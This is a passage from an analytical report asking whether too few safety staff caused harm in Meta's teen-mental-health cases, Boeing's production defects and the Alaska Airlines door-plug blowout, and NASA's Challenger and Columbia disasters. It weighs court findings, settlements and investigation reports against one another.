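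The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta knowingly damaged children's mental health and hid what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, so jurors did not have to trace the history of any one child. They set a penalty of $375 million. According to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, this reflects the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, which works out to 75,000 violations. The penalty is based on the number of violations and does not measure how much harm teenagers suffered.

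In August, in the remedies phase of that case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, of which $420 million is for treating young people and the rest mainly for prevention and screening, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also told Meta to keep improving its tools for estimating users' ages, to try to build a model that detects children under 13, and to give schools a way to report them. Meta would need staff to do these things, but it can decide how many to assign. It has said it will appeal.

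In October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a far larger sum, $25 billion, in a separate case over the harvesting of Facebook users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. That award was not a finding about teenagers. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that jurors had found millions of violations over privacy but rejected the state's claims that Facebook lied about removing harmful content. Other accounts describe the verdict more broadly. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, includes misinformation and hate speech among the subjects on which Facebook misled people.

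One part of Mathew's ruling does bear on how far to trust insiders. Hendricks reports that Mathew found Facebook had overruled its own employees by continuing to make promises they had warned it couldn't keep. That finding concerns what the company told users, and has no direct bearing on how many people it employed to protect teenagers.

### Why the settlements prove so little

The biggest case about teenagers never reached a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, saying that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States' Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the claims. She sent the case to an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her. Those rulings meant only that the states had enough of a case to go to trial.

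The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the states announced a settlement, which nearly every state and territory joined. Deese (2026) reports in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* that the settlement is worth at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other platforms adopt comparable protections. Later reports put the total at up to $18 billion.

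In a settlement, no judge or jury decides whether the accusations are true. A company that thinks it has a 20% chance of losing $60 billion might sensibly pay $12 billion to avoid the risk, even if it believes it did nothing wrong. (These odds are invented.) Plaintiffs give up the chance of a larger award for similar reasons. Still, the size of the payment suggests that Meta saw a serious danger of losing, which is some evidence that the states' case was strong.

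The settlement doesn't show which of the states' claims were strong. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 and of lying about safety. They could have won on the data claim without proving that Instagram had made any teenager depressed. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much Meta paid to settle each accusation.

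The individual cases since March have ended without a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles either settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. In October a trial was due to test the claims of S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18, against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. during jury selection, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. That left Snap as the only defendant, and it settled with both teenagers on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

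Kaley's case remains the only one of these Los Angeles test cases in which a jury has decided whether Meta harmed a particular young person. KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* reports that a federal appeals court allowed thousands of similar suits to proceed in August, so more verdicts may follow.

### Would more safety staff have prevented it?

Even if the Los Angeles verdict survives the appeal and the more worrying studies are right, it wouldn't follow that Kaley suffered because Meta had too few safety staff. The experiments compare people who use Instagram with people who don't. Testing the staffing claim would require comparing Instagram as it was with Instagram run by a larger safety team.

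The trials didn't make that comparison, partly because of American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta could invoke this protection against a plaintiff who argued that it had employed too few moderators to remove harmful posts. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user moves down the page. Because courts have had little occasion to consider staffing, the lack of a finding on it is weak evidence that it made no difference.

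The design argument does compete with the staffing argument, though. If infinite scroll harmed Kaley, the executives who decided to keep it could have prevented that harm. Forty-five more employees working on bullying and self-harm would not have had the authority to remove it.

Cosmetic surgery filters alter a photograph to show what someone might look like after an operation. According to court filings by the states, Meta's staff and several executives recommended banning them, and Zuckerberg vetoed the ban in 2020. The company had enough people to notice the problem, study it and propose a solution. With twice as many, Zuckerberg could still have vetoed the ban. The August settlement forbids these filters for users under 18.

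The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, is a harder test because the harm came from the kind of material that safety staff are employed to remove. She killed herself in 2017 after seeing a great deal of content about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022 the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. An inquest can't decide civil liability, but this was an official finding about one child and one kind of content.

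Meta's head of health and well-being policy, Elizabeth Lagone, told the inquest that most of the Instagram posts she was shown had complied with the company's rules at the time, and conceded that a couple had not. More moderators enforcing those rules would have left most of the posts up. The best argument for blaming a staff shortage here is that a larger team might have persuaded the company to change the rules sooner, but no one has produced evidence that it would have.

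Kaley was 20 in 2026, so she was about 13 when the company refused Ginsberg's request and about 15 when it refused Clegg's. New staff would have needed months to get anything done, and by her own account she had become addicted as a child. Clegg's 45 people would probably have come too late to prevent her addiction, although they might have limited the later harm. The dates fit S.J.'s case better. She was about 9 in 2019, roughly the age when she says she began using Instagram, and about 11 when Clegg wrote to Zuckerberg. Her case might have been a better test of the refusals' effect, but it ended in a settlement.

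Nothing made public so far establishes that thin safety staffing harmed these teenagers, but the claim is plausible for some kinds of harm. A teenager who reports a threat or a sexual approach and waits days for an answer may well suffer because nobody was free to read the report. To prove this, a plaintiff would need the record of that report, the length of the queue and some reason to think a prompt reply would have prevented the harm.

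The August settlement may produce records of this sort. It requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content, and it gives an independent auditor wide access to the company's information. Response time is a much better standard of adequacy than headcount because it measures whether the work gets done. But it will be difficult to tell how much the faster replies help, because the settlement also imposes daily time limits, a block on overnight use and a ban on showing teenagers how many likes a post has. If teenagers' mental health improves, any of these could be the reason.

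## Did Boeing cut its inspectors, and did that cause its production defects?

Boeing planned to remove 900 of the roughly 3,000 quality inspector jobs in its factories around Seattle in 2019 and 2020. It did remove thousands of inspections, but nobody has shown that it cut anywhere near 900 inspectors. The best-known claim about Boeing's staffing, that it did cut those 900 inspectors, is probably wrong.

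### What happened to the 900 jobs

Boeing's inspectors check mechanics' finished work and sign for it. In late 2018 the company told the machinists' union that it would drop many of these checks. *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019), in *The Seattle Times*, reported that mechanics would sign off more of their own work, and that for some jobs inspectors would check one part in every 100 or 1,000 instead of all of them. Boeing said it would move the affected inspectors to other work. *Boeing braces for battle* (Tully, 2024) gives the example of finding the root causes of the most frequent defects.

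By May 2021, some accounts described the plan as something Boeing had already done. The blog post *Boeing Still Can’t Build Planes, Part 4⁹* quotes a news report that said the company had recalled at least some of "as many as 900" inspectors laid off in 2019. It also reproduces a message in which Gates wrote that Boeing had cut hundreds of inspector jobs. The machinists' union, the IAM, wrote in an undated article that Boeing had recalled "many of our laid-off inspectors". But a union spokeswoman could not say how many inspectors had lost their jobs or how many had come back, so the 900 figure probably came from the plan rather than a count.

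*Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (Gates, 2024) then reported that the union's opposition and the two 737 MAX crashes had kept Boeing from ever making the 900 cuts. The company told Gates that it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles". Boeing (2024) also announced that its commercial aircraft division had 20% more quality inspectors than in 2019, and Tully puts the new total at around 3,600. Gates's later account deserves more weight than his earlier message because he had followed the story from the start and was in effect correcting himself, although he may have relied on Boeing's word.

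These accounts can be reconciled, because Boeing compared 2019 with 2024 and its workforce could have shrunk and recovered in between. Tully reports that about 6,000 union members, almost 20%, left between 2019 and 2021, when regulators had grounded the MAX and the pandemic had cut airline traffic by as much as 96%. Some inspectors may have lost their jobs then because there were few aeroplanes to inspect, regardless of what happened to the plan. A count of inspectors for each year from 2018 to 2023, with layoffs, transfers and recalls listed separately, would settle the question, but Boeing has given only the overall change.

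Eight months after Gates reported that the cuts had not happened, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) still listed "eliminating 900 quality inspectors in 2019 and 2020" among Boeing's apparent actions. It cited a June memo in which the subcommittee had written only that Boeing "aimed to eliminate" the positions.

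### The inspections Boeing did remove

The evidence that Boeing removed inspections is much better. Tully reports that, by the union's count, inspections on each 737 MAX fell from 14,300 to around 11,000 between 2017 and 2019, a drop of more than a fifth. The union says Boeing began removing inspections at its Renton factory in 2017 without telling the union.

According to the June memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the FAA told Boeing in November 2017 that replacing inspections with "verifications" was "not acceptable". Verifications rely on data instead of a direct look at the aeroplane. Boeing promised to revise its documents but continued to remove inspections.

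The union had more success. In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review every set of removed inspections, and in 2020 the committee took ten cases to the FAA. Tully reports that in May 2021 the agency found that Boeing had broken its rules in all ten. The FAA wrote that Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers who lacked the right training or certification, and that it could find no process explaining how the company justified removing mandatory inspections. The FAA thus upheld several of the inspectors' objections that managers had at first rejected.

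It is less clear whether Boeing has restored all the inspections. The company told Gates in January 2024 that it had reinstated any checks removed under the plan, but Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president of quality, told accident investigators, "We are undoing much of what was done." She added that she did not think the company had properly considered the risks. The FAA told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Boeing had corrected the faults identified in 2021, but the subcommittee found that workers making some parts and sub-assemblies around Seattle and in Salt Lake City could still inspect their own work. Boeing has probably restored most of the inspections, though an anonymous whistleblower told the subcommittee that some processes still had none.

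### Did fewer inspections mean more defects?

Boeing expected the opposite. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president of quality, who came from the car industry, said that inspections found at most 87% of defects, and that better tools and simpler designs would prevent them. The company's figures showed 20% fewer defects per aeroplane in 2018 than in 2017. But several inspectors said that managers pressed them to have faults fixed without recording them, and the FAA had confirmed a complaint that workers at the Everett factory altered finished wiring without recording the changes. Defects may therefore not have fallen as the figures showed.

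An internal audit from the end of 2018 is more useful, because the auditors watched the work. Gates reports in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that they observed 1,200 of 60,000 jobs involving electrical grounding, which protects an aircraft from lightning and static electricity. The mechanics did 93% of the jobs correctly, short of the required 95%. Boeing had to bring back full inspection of this work until ten aeroplanes in a row met the standard. Its spokesman said the system had "worked as designed" because the audit had found the problem.

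That is a fair defence of the audit, but the numbers also suggest that the inspectors had been doing a lot. If the sample was representative, about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs were faulty. Inspectors who caught 87% of the faults would have missed about 550 of them. With no inspectors, all 4,200 would have gone on to the later checks that Boeing says every aeroplane must pass. Even a factory that just met the 95% standard would have produced 3,000 faulty jobs. (The 87% is Boeing's best case for inspections in general, and mechanics may work more carefully when an auditor is watching, so these figures are rough.)

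Cutting inspections may have caused serious problems with the 787's fuselage. Boeing began finding gaps in 787 fuselages in 2020, and it delivered almost no 787s between that autumn and August 2022. Tully says the quality plan had ended inspectors' in-person checks on most shimming, the filling of tiny gaps between sections of an aeroplane with thin slivers of metal. But a factory can produce bad gaps with or without inspectors, and neither Gates nor Tully compares the aeroplanes built before Boeing dropped the checks with those built afterwards. Without that comparison, we can't confidently blame the gaps on the missing inspections.

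Removing inspections probably let more defects get past the first check. It is unknown how many of them reached an airline or whether any hurt anyone.

### How the door plug lost its bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the cabin wall beside row 26. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards, but Boeing had delivered the aeroplane without them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how this happened.

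The trouble began when Boeing staff at Renton noted five faulty rivets beside the plug on 1 September 2023. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, was responsible for replacing them. On 6 September one of its contract mechanics recorded that he had replaced them, and a contract inspector also signed the record. Boeing's quality staff looked at the rivets the same day and found they were "just painted over".

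To replace the rivets properly, Spirit's workers needed someone at Boeing to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and called for an inspector to check the result. On the evening of 17 September, someone wrote in the factory's tracking system that any removal would have to be written up first. The plug was opened the next morning, but nobody wrote the record.

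Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September. A photograph workers sent at about 18:39 shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible bolt locations. The next day an inspector signed off the related insulation work. She checked that the paperwork for the rivets was complete but did not look at the aeroplane, where wall panels already covered the plug. The investigators never learned who opened the plug or who closed it.

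Only the factory's door team was supposed to do this work. It had 24 members, but one man with about 25 years' experience usually handled the plugs, and he was on leave on both days. The four other members investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. The whole team worked the day shift, so none of them was on duty when somebody closed the plug.

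Less experienced workers could not easily have learned what to do from the instructions. The document on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions about when to write a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years, and between 2018 and 2023 Boeing or the FAA raised 16 cases of possible rule-breaking that involved it.

### What the investigators blamed

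The Board found that the probable cause was Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight", which left workers unable to follow the removal process reliably. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. The FAA had only five inspectors assigned to 737 production at the time, and after the accident it moved to hire more than 15 for Boeing and its suppliers. The Board criticised how the FAA planned audits and tracked repeated violations, but did not say the agency had too few people.

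Boeing had also lost experienced workers and hired many people with little or no manufacturing experience. In a separate finding, the Board said that Boeing "missed an opportunity" to protect quality when it failed to assess the risks. The head of the 737 programme said that about half of its employees had more than ten years' experience a decade earlier, compared with 25% or 30% now. The Board's finding is not part of the probable cause, but it supports insiders who said that Boeing had lost too much skill.

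Inexperience made the mistake more likely, but it did not cause the accident alone. Boeing had inexperienced people all over the factory, yet when operators inspected the door plugs on the other 737-9s, every aeroplane they checked had all of these bolts. The accident aeroplane left the factory without them only because a record was also missing, an expert was absent and an inspection was done from paperwork.

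The investigation gives little support to the idea that Boeing had too few inspectors. In the invented factory discussed earlier, an unexamined part was a reason to suspect a staff cut. At Boeing, nobody examined the closed plug because no record called for an inspection, and having more inspectors would not have changed that. When the paperwork did call for an inspection, Boeing's quality staff caught the painted-over rivets within a day.

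Overall numbers also make a shortage of inspectors look less likely. Boeing's monthly 737 production fell from about 52 before the crashes to between 30 and 38 before the door-plug accident, while its total number of inspectors rose by a fifth. That doesn't prove Boeing had enough inspectors, since they also covered other models and newer mechanics probably needed more checking.

There is a better case for blaming the defects on the removal of inspections than on the removal of inspectors. In 2019 two inspectors told Gates that in some areas mechanics could already close up part of an aeroplane without a final look by an inspector. A final look might well have revealed the four empty bolt holes on the Alaska Airlines aeroplane. But the insulation job on that aeroplane still had inspection steps. Boeing's later review found that the inspector had signed the last step without repeating those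 inspections, contrary to her training. Nothing in the report suggests that she did this because she was overworked.

The staffing argument is strongest for the door team. Only one person there was used to opening plugs, and nobody covered evenings. A headcount would not have revealed these gaps, because 24 people seems like enough. More trained door mechanics could have prevented the problem, but Boeing could also have avoided it with the mechanics it had. Lund said that the proper course would have been to keep a door team member late or wait until the next day.

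The Board could not determine whether production pressure was a problem, because the workers it interviewed had mixed views and a long work stoppage prevented a wider survey. Board member Michael Graham was "skeptical" that, even with proper records, Boeing's systems at the time could have caught errors of this kind and prevented a similar accident.

Boeing has since worked on most of the weaknesses investigators identified. It now requires new door mechanics to perform each task ten times under supervision. It has also designed a plug with bolts that stay attached by cords when removed. The design prevents workers from fitting the wall panel until the plug is secure. Chokshi (2025), in *Boeing tackles quality with a ‘war on defects’*, reports that the company halved the instructions for removing parts and that out-of-sequence work at Renton fell by about 75%. Boeing also added inspections,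 so its response does not show that inspectors were unimportant.

### The FAA's audit and Boeing's survey

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks examining 737 production. Fortune (2024), citing a person familiar with the results, reported that the Renton factory failed 33 of the 89 aspects reviewed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained the details, which listed 97 alleged violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit.

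The FAA's routine audits at Renton produced 68 alleged violations in the year to September 2023, compared with 97 in the special audit. For the special audit, the FAA used about 35 people and gave Boeing around 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one or two weeks. The higher count may therefore reflect a more thorough search, and does not show that the factory had become worse.

The causes of the violations are more informative than their number. The FAA reviewed the explanations that Boeing had given for violations over the previous three years and found that the most common was "employee proficiency, failing to follow processes". That review did not cover the audit's 97 new allegations, but the audit did record 23 new examples of the same problem. The category is very broad. It includes workers who need training because they don't know how to do a job, and workers who know a rule but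 ignore it, perhaps because the rule is poor or their manager is in a hurry.

One of the audit's examples shows why adding inspectors might not help. A door mechanic took a one-inch piece of a ruler from his wallet and used it to measure a gap. Nobody had authorised or calibrated it, but he had used it for at least three years, said the other door mechanics did the same, and was teaching the method to a trainee. An inspector told the FAA that he had seen the mechanic do this. The mechanic also said that workers had complained about lacking the right tool and that nothing had happened. If that is true, this was an overruled objection as well as a violation.

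In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing employees. Only 47% responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." The other 53% includes people who gave neutral answers, and the double negative may have confused some respondents, so not all of them were admitting to lowering their standards. The result is still bad, and workers seem to have been more worried about the schedule than about training or tools, where 64% and 63% responded favourably.

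The subcommittee's staff suggested that pressure might have been worse in 2018, when Boeing was building up to 52 of the aircraft a month, than in 2024, when the FAA had capped production at 38. That is plausible and fits what Pierson said about Renton at the time. But inexperienced workers may feel more pressure at 38 a month than experienced ones felt at 52. The survey can't show in which year pressure was worse, and it provides no direct evidence about the number of inspectors.

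### The missing parts

Some insiders claimed instead that Boeing had lost track of faulty parts, which might then end up on aeroplanes. Sam Mohawk, who investigated quality problems at Renton, filed a complaint with the US workplace safety agency in June 2024. He said reports of faulty parts had risen 300% since before the MAX grounding, and that the 737 programme was losing hundreds of such parts. He also alleged that managers ordered staff to delete the records, and that Boeing moved most of about 60 improperly stored parts out of sight before an FAA inspection in June 2023. Mohawk said the inspectors required Boeing to add storage space and workers after seeing the remaining parts.

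In its 2024 audit, the FAA found that Renton had no process for controlling scrapped parts after they left secure storage, an unlocked storage area with a part inside, and an instruction that wrongly allowed quality staff to delete records. These findings make Mohawk's account of poor record-keeping more credible, but they do not show that anyone hid parts from the FAA or that a lost part was ever installed.

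The FAA came closer to confirming an older complaint. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, complained to the agency in January 2017. The FAA found that the factory had lost 53 faulty parts, with 176 records still to check, and that its staff had not followed the approved process. In a 2024 deposition, Barnett also said that one inspector in South Carolina sometimes covered 50 to 100 mechanics, compared with about nine in the Seattle area.

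The FAA confirmed that parts were lost, but it did not test that ratio or attribute the losses to it. Barnett offered another explanation, that managers had given production workers keys to the room where Boeing kept the faulty parts. If he was right, taking back the keys would have prevented more losses than hiring more inspectors.

Merle Meyers, a former quality manager at Everett, likewise blamed pressure to keep production moving. The Herald's *Ex-Everett Boeing manager says workers mishandled parts to meet deadlines* reports that in 2021 his team found employees taking parts before anyone could inspect them. Boeing replied, without denying this, that it took such violations seriously and that its quality team played an important role in finding problems.

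Faulty parts have reached finished aircraft. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay at least $17 million to settle several FAA cases, one of which involved non-conforming wing components on 178 of its 737 MAX aircraft. But the subcommittee does not trace those components to the kind of lost-parts problem Mohawk and Barnett described. Someone would have to find one of the missing parts on an aircraft to make that connection.

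## What did the Challenger and Columbia inquiries conclude about NASA's safety staff?

The Challenger and Columbia inquiries both found that cuts had weakened NASA's safety organisation, and both connected that weakness to the deaths. They were much clearer about whom the safety staff reported to than about how many staff there should have been. Neither inquiry showed that a larger safety staff would have stopped Challenger's launch or saved Columbia.

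### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's boosters. On 28 January 1986 hot gas got past the seal in one joint, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Engineers at Thiokol had tried to postpone the launch because the forecast was colder than for any earlier flight and they doubted that the O-rings would seal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the two accidents, describes their conference call with NASA the evening before the launch. The call linked 34 people in Utah, at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers wanted no launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, answered, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch,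 next April?"

Roger Boisjoly, who had asked for more people to work on the seals the previous July, could not prove the danger. "I had no data to quantify it," he said later. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which a senior vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Only the managers voted, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. Nobody spoke when a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

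The objection to launching Challenger is among the best documented of those that were overruled, but it came from booster engineers, and nobody from NASA's safety staff took part in the call where they raised it.

### What the Rogers Commission said about staffing

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, reported in June 1986. Its chapter titles show how it ranked the causes. It discussed the failed joint under "The Cause of the Accident", the decision to launch under "The Contributing Cause of the Accident", and safety staff two chapters later, under "The Silent Safety Program".

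After many hours of testimony, the commissioners noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff, and that no one had thought to invite them to the conference call. The chapter's first finding was that staff cuts at Marshall and NASA headquarters had "seriously limited capability" in safety, reliability and quality assurance. NASA had apparently assumed that it needed less of this work once it declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, although more flights meant more problems to track.

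The Commission reported that the chief engineer at NASA headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, or about a third of one full-time job in total.

The chapter gives no headcount for Marshall from before or after the cuts. It relies on interviews with Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance. Bunn knew whether his own department had shrunk, but he also had a motive to blame its size for what it had missed, so personnel records would have been better evidence.

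The Commission was more confident that the cuts made flights less safe in general than that they caused the Challenger accident. It stated without qualification that the decline in Marshall's safety workforce "adversely affected mission safety", but wrote only that an effective safety organisation "could have taken action to prevent" the accident, and that it "might have been avoided" if the safety programme had functioned properly.

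The Commission came closest to blaming staffing when it discussed the testimony of Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Aldrich had described five failures of communication or organisation behind the launch decision, and the Commission attributed four of them to the safety programme. It wrote that a "properly staffed, supported, and robust safety organization might well have avoided these faults". That is a fairly strong claim, but an organisation could be properly staffed without being properly supported, and the Commission did not say which mattered more.

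### Would more safety staff have stopped the launch?

The history of the seals is the best argument that they would have. Only one of the shuttle's first nine flights had a problem with an O-ring in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the 25th, which was Challenger's last, more than half did. Finding such trends was part of the safety staff's job, but nobody had analysed this one. Bunn admitted that "the data just jumps off the page at you" when it is properly assembled.

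It is hard to blame this on a shortage of people, since one person could have reviewed 25 flights. There is better evidence of overwork from just before the launch. O-ring erosion had occurred again on the previous flight, and people at NASA knew about it, but nobody had entered it in the problem-tracking system by the time Challenger took off. This suggests that the department couldn't keep up. Still, managers had already accepted so much erosion that one more case would probably not have alarmed them.

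Safety staff also made mistakes that a larger staff might have repeated. Since 1982, NASA had classified the joint as a part with no reliable backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still listed it as having a backup, which Bunn called "a sheer quality escape". In 1983 the director of safety at Johnson Space Center submitted a change that freed Marshall from reporting many of its problems to the shuttle programme's managers. He later said he had been trying to streamline the system.

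A larger safety department at Marshall would not have been more independent, because its director reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware the department checked.

A staff shortage on Boisjoly's own team is more clearly connected to the launch. After a flight in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, engineers found hot gas had reached the second of the two O-rings sealing a joint. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the O-rings, but the work "stayed on the back burner", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A year later Boisjoly lost the argument about cold weather because he had no data. With the extra people he had requested, his team might have had it.

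This is a more specific link between a shortage and the accident than any the Rogers Commission described for safety staff. It is also uncertain, because the Board blamed the delay on a belief that such cold was unlikely to return and that the seals could withstand it. Managers who believed that might have assigned any extra engineers to other work.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had gradually come to accept a defect as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". In her view, they had not knowingly traded the crew's safety for the schedule.

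The Columbia investigators consulted Vaughan and used her idea of the "normalization of deviance" to explain both accidents. The shuttle's designers had not expected any erosion of the O-rings. When it first appeared, engineers studied it and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. They came to see erosion as normal and took every safe return as evidence that it was harmless. When worse damage appeared, they widened the limits of what they would accept. Each decision seemed reasonable by itself, and NASA approved each one in its formal prelaunch reviews.

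If Vaughan is right, adding safety staff who shared the same assumptions would have done little good. But resources could still have mattered. The Board thought the schedule and a "shoestring budget" had influenced NASA as much as its definition of the risk did. Engineers were looking at incidents separately, so an outsider with time to study the whole series might have broken the pattern.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, took a harsher view ten years before Vaughan's book, comparing launching shuttles with known problems to playing Russian roulette. The Board replied that this description was "only possible in hindsight", because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff thought they were dealing with a minor problem.

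That is probably true of most of the managers, but the reply goes too far. Boisjoly's 1985 memo had already warned of deaths. Vaughan explains very well why NASA was still flying with a faulty seal in 1986, but her argument is less convincing about why Thiokol gave way that night. The managers heard their own engineers object, obtained no new data and changed the company's recommendation within one evening. They may have sincerely thought the risk was small, and Vaughan's defenders can point out that NASA's customs required numbers the engineers didn't have. But the Board wrote that Thiokol was "not willing to be responsible for a delay".

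### The cuts before Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The impact damaged the wing's heat protection, and the shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* recounts that engineers had once worried a great deal about falling foam. By 2003 managers thought of it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece had hit one of the boosters, and managers twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

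The staffing facts are better documented for Columbia than for Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. From 1993 to 2002, the programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 to 17,462. At headquarters, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

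However, those figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle. The Board's evidence about safety staff is more piecemeal. The programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. Some people held several safety jobs at once, in one case at least three, so the shortage did not show in a list of job titles. NASA had also cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. The Board said the safety organisation suffered from "chronic understaffing", but it did not say how many people would have been enough.

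The Columbia board was unsure whether NASA's budgets had made the shuttle unsafe, writing that "There is no straightforward answer." Outside reviewers judged in 1994 that the first cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency. NASA then concluded that it could cut another 5,900 people without compromising safety, and it cut them. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, said in 1994 that warnings about the effect of budget cuts on safety were "a bunch of crap". In 1999 he told the White House that there was a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the money for safety upgrades was inadequate. In 2000 NASA decided that the staff cuts had gone too far and began hiring. The board agreed, writing that the shuttle programme "was operating too close to too many margins."

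Some insiders had predicted a disaster, but not the kind that destroyed Columbia. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton about what he called "the biggest threat to the safety of the crew since the Challenger disaster". He meant NASA's plan to stop having separate government and contractor teams check each other's work as they prepared the shuttle. But foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, including years when both teams were at work, so keeping both would probably not have saved Columbia.

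Richard Blomberg's warning about postponed upgrades has a similar problem, because none of the planned safety upgrades that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed would have stopped foam from falling or strengthened the front edge of the wing. The upgrades included new tyres, cockpit electronics, power units, engine improvements and a better way of welding the fuel tank.

### Who paid the safety staff

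After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with enough staff, independence from the programmes it checked and direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the administrator, but the Columbia investigators found that the office never received direct authority over safety work at the space centres.

The centres' safety offices still depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. A programme "bought" safety services from a centre, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received. Government auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it. At Johnson, one division chief worked for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at the same time, and had to independently assess his own activities.

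These arrangements are a different problem from a shortage of people, because NASA could have doubled its safety staff and still left all of them dependent on the shuttle programme for their jobs.

### The requests for pictures of the wing

The day after the launch, NASA engineers saw film of the foam hitting Columbia. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, whether military equipment could photograph the wing in orbit. Hale agreed and pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to a case study by NASA (2011). More senior managers then cancelled the request and apologised to the Defense Department for not going through "proper channels".

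This was the first of three requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, wrote to colleagues on 21 January, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Managers told his team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how. The pictures would have been the best evidence of that need. The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reports that Rocha was flabbergasted when he learned that Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, had decided not to seek the pictures. He drafted an angry email around 22 January but never sent it.

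Ham later said she had never learned of the requests. According to The New York Times (2003), she had heard that someone wanted pictures and had spent much of 22 January unsuccessfully asking who. Rocha said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting Ham led.

Ham could have decided against pictures without knowing who wanted them, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict, but they make the case less clear-cut than Thiokol's. Managers cancelled one request and obstructed another, but Rocha never sent the most forceful objection, which he had drafted.

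Pictures might not have saved the crew. Furniss reported that Board chairman Harold Gehman told Congress during the investigation that it was unknown whether they would have changed the outcome. NASA would also have needed a way to repair the wing or rescue the astronauts, and managers had assumed without studying the question that neither was possible.

### How far the Board blamed staffing

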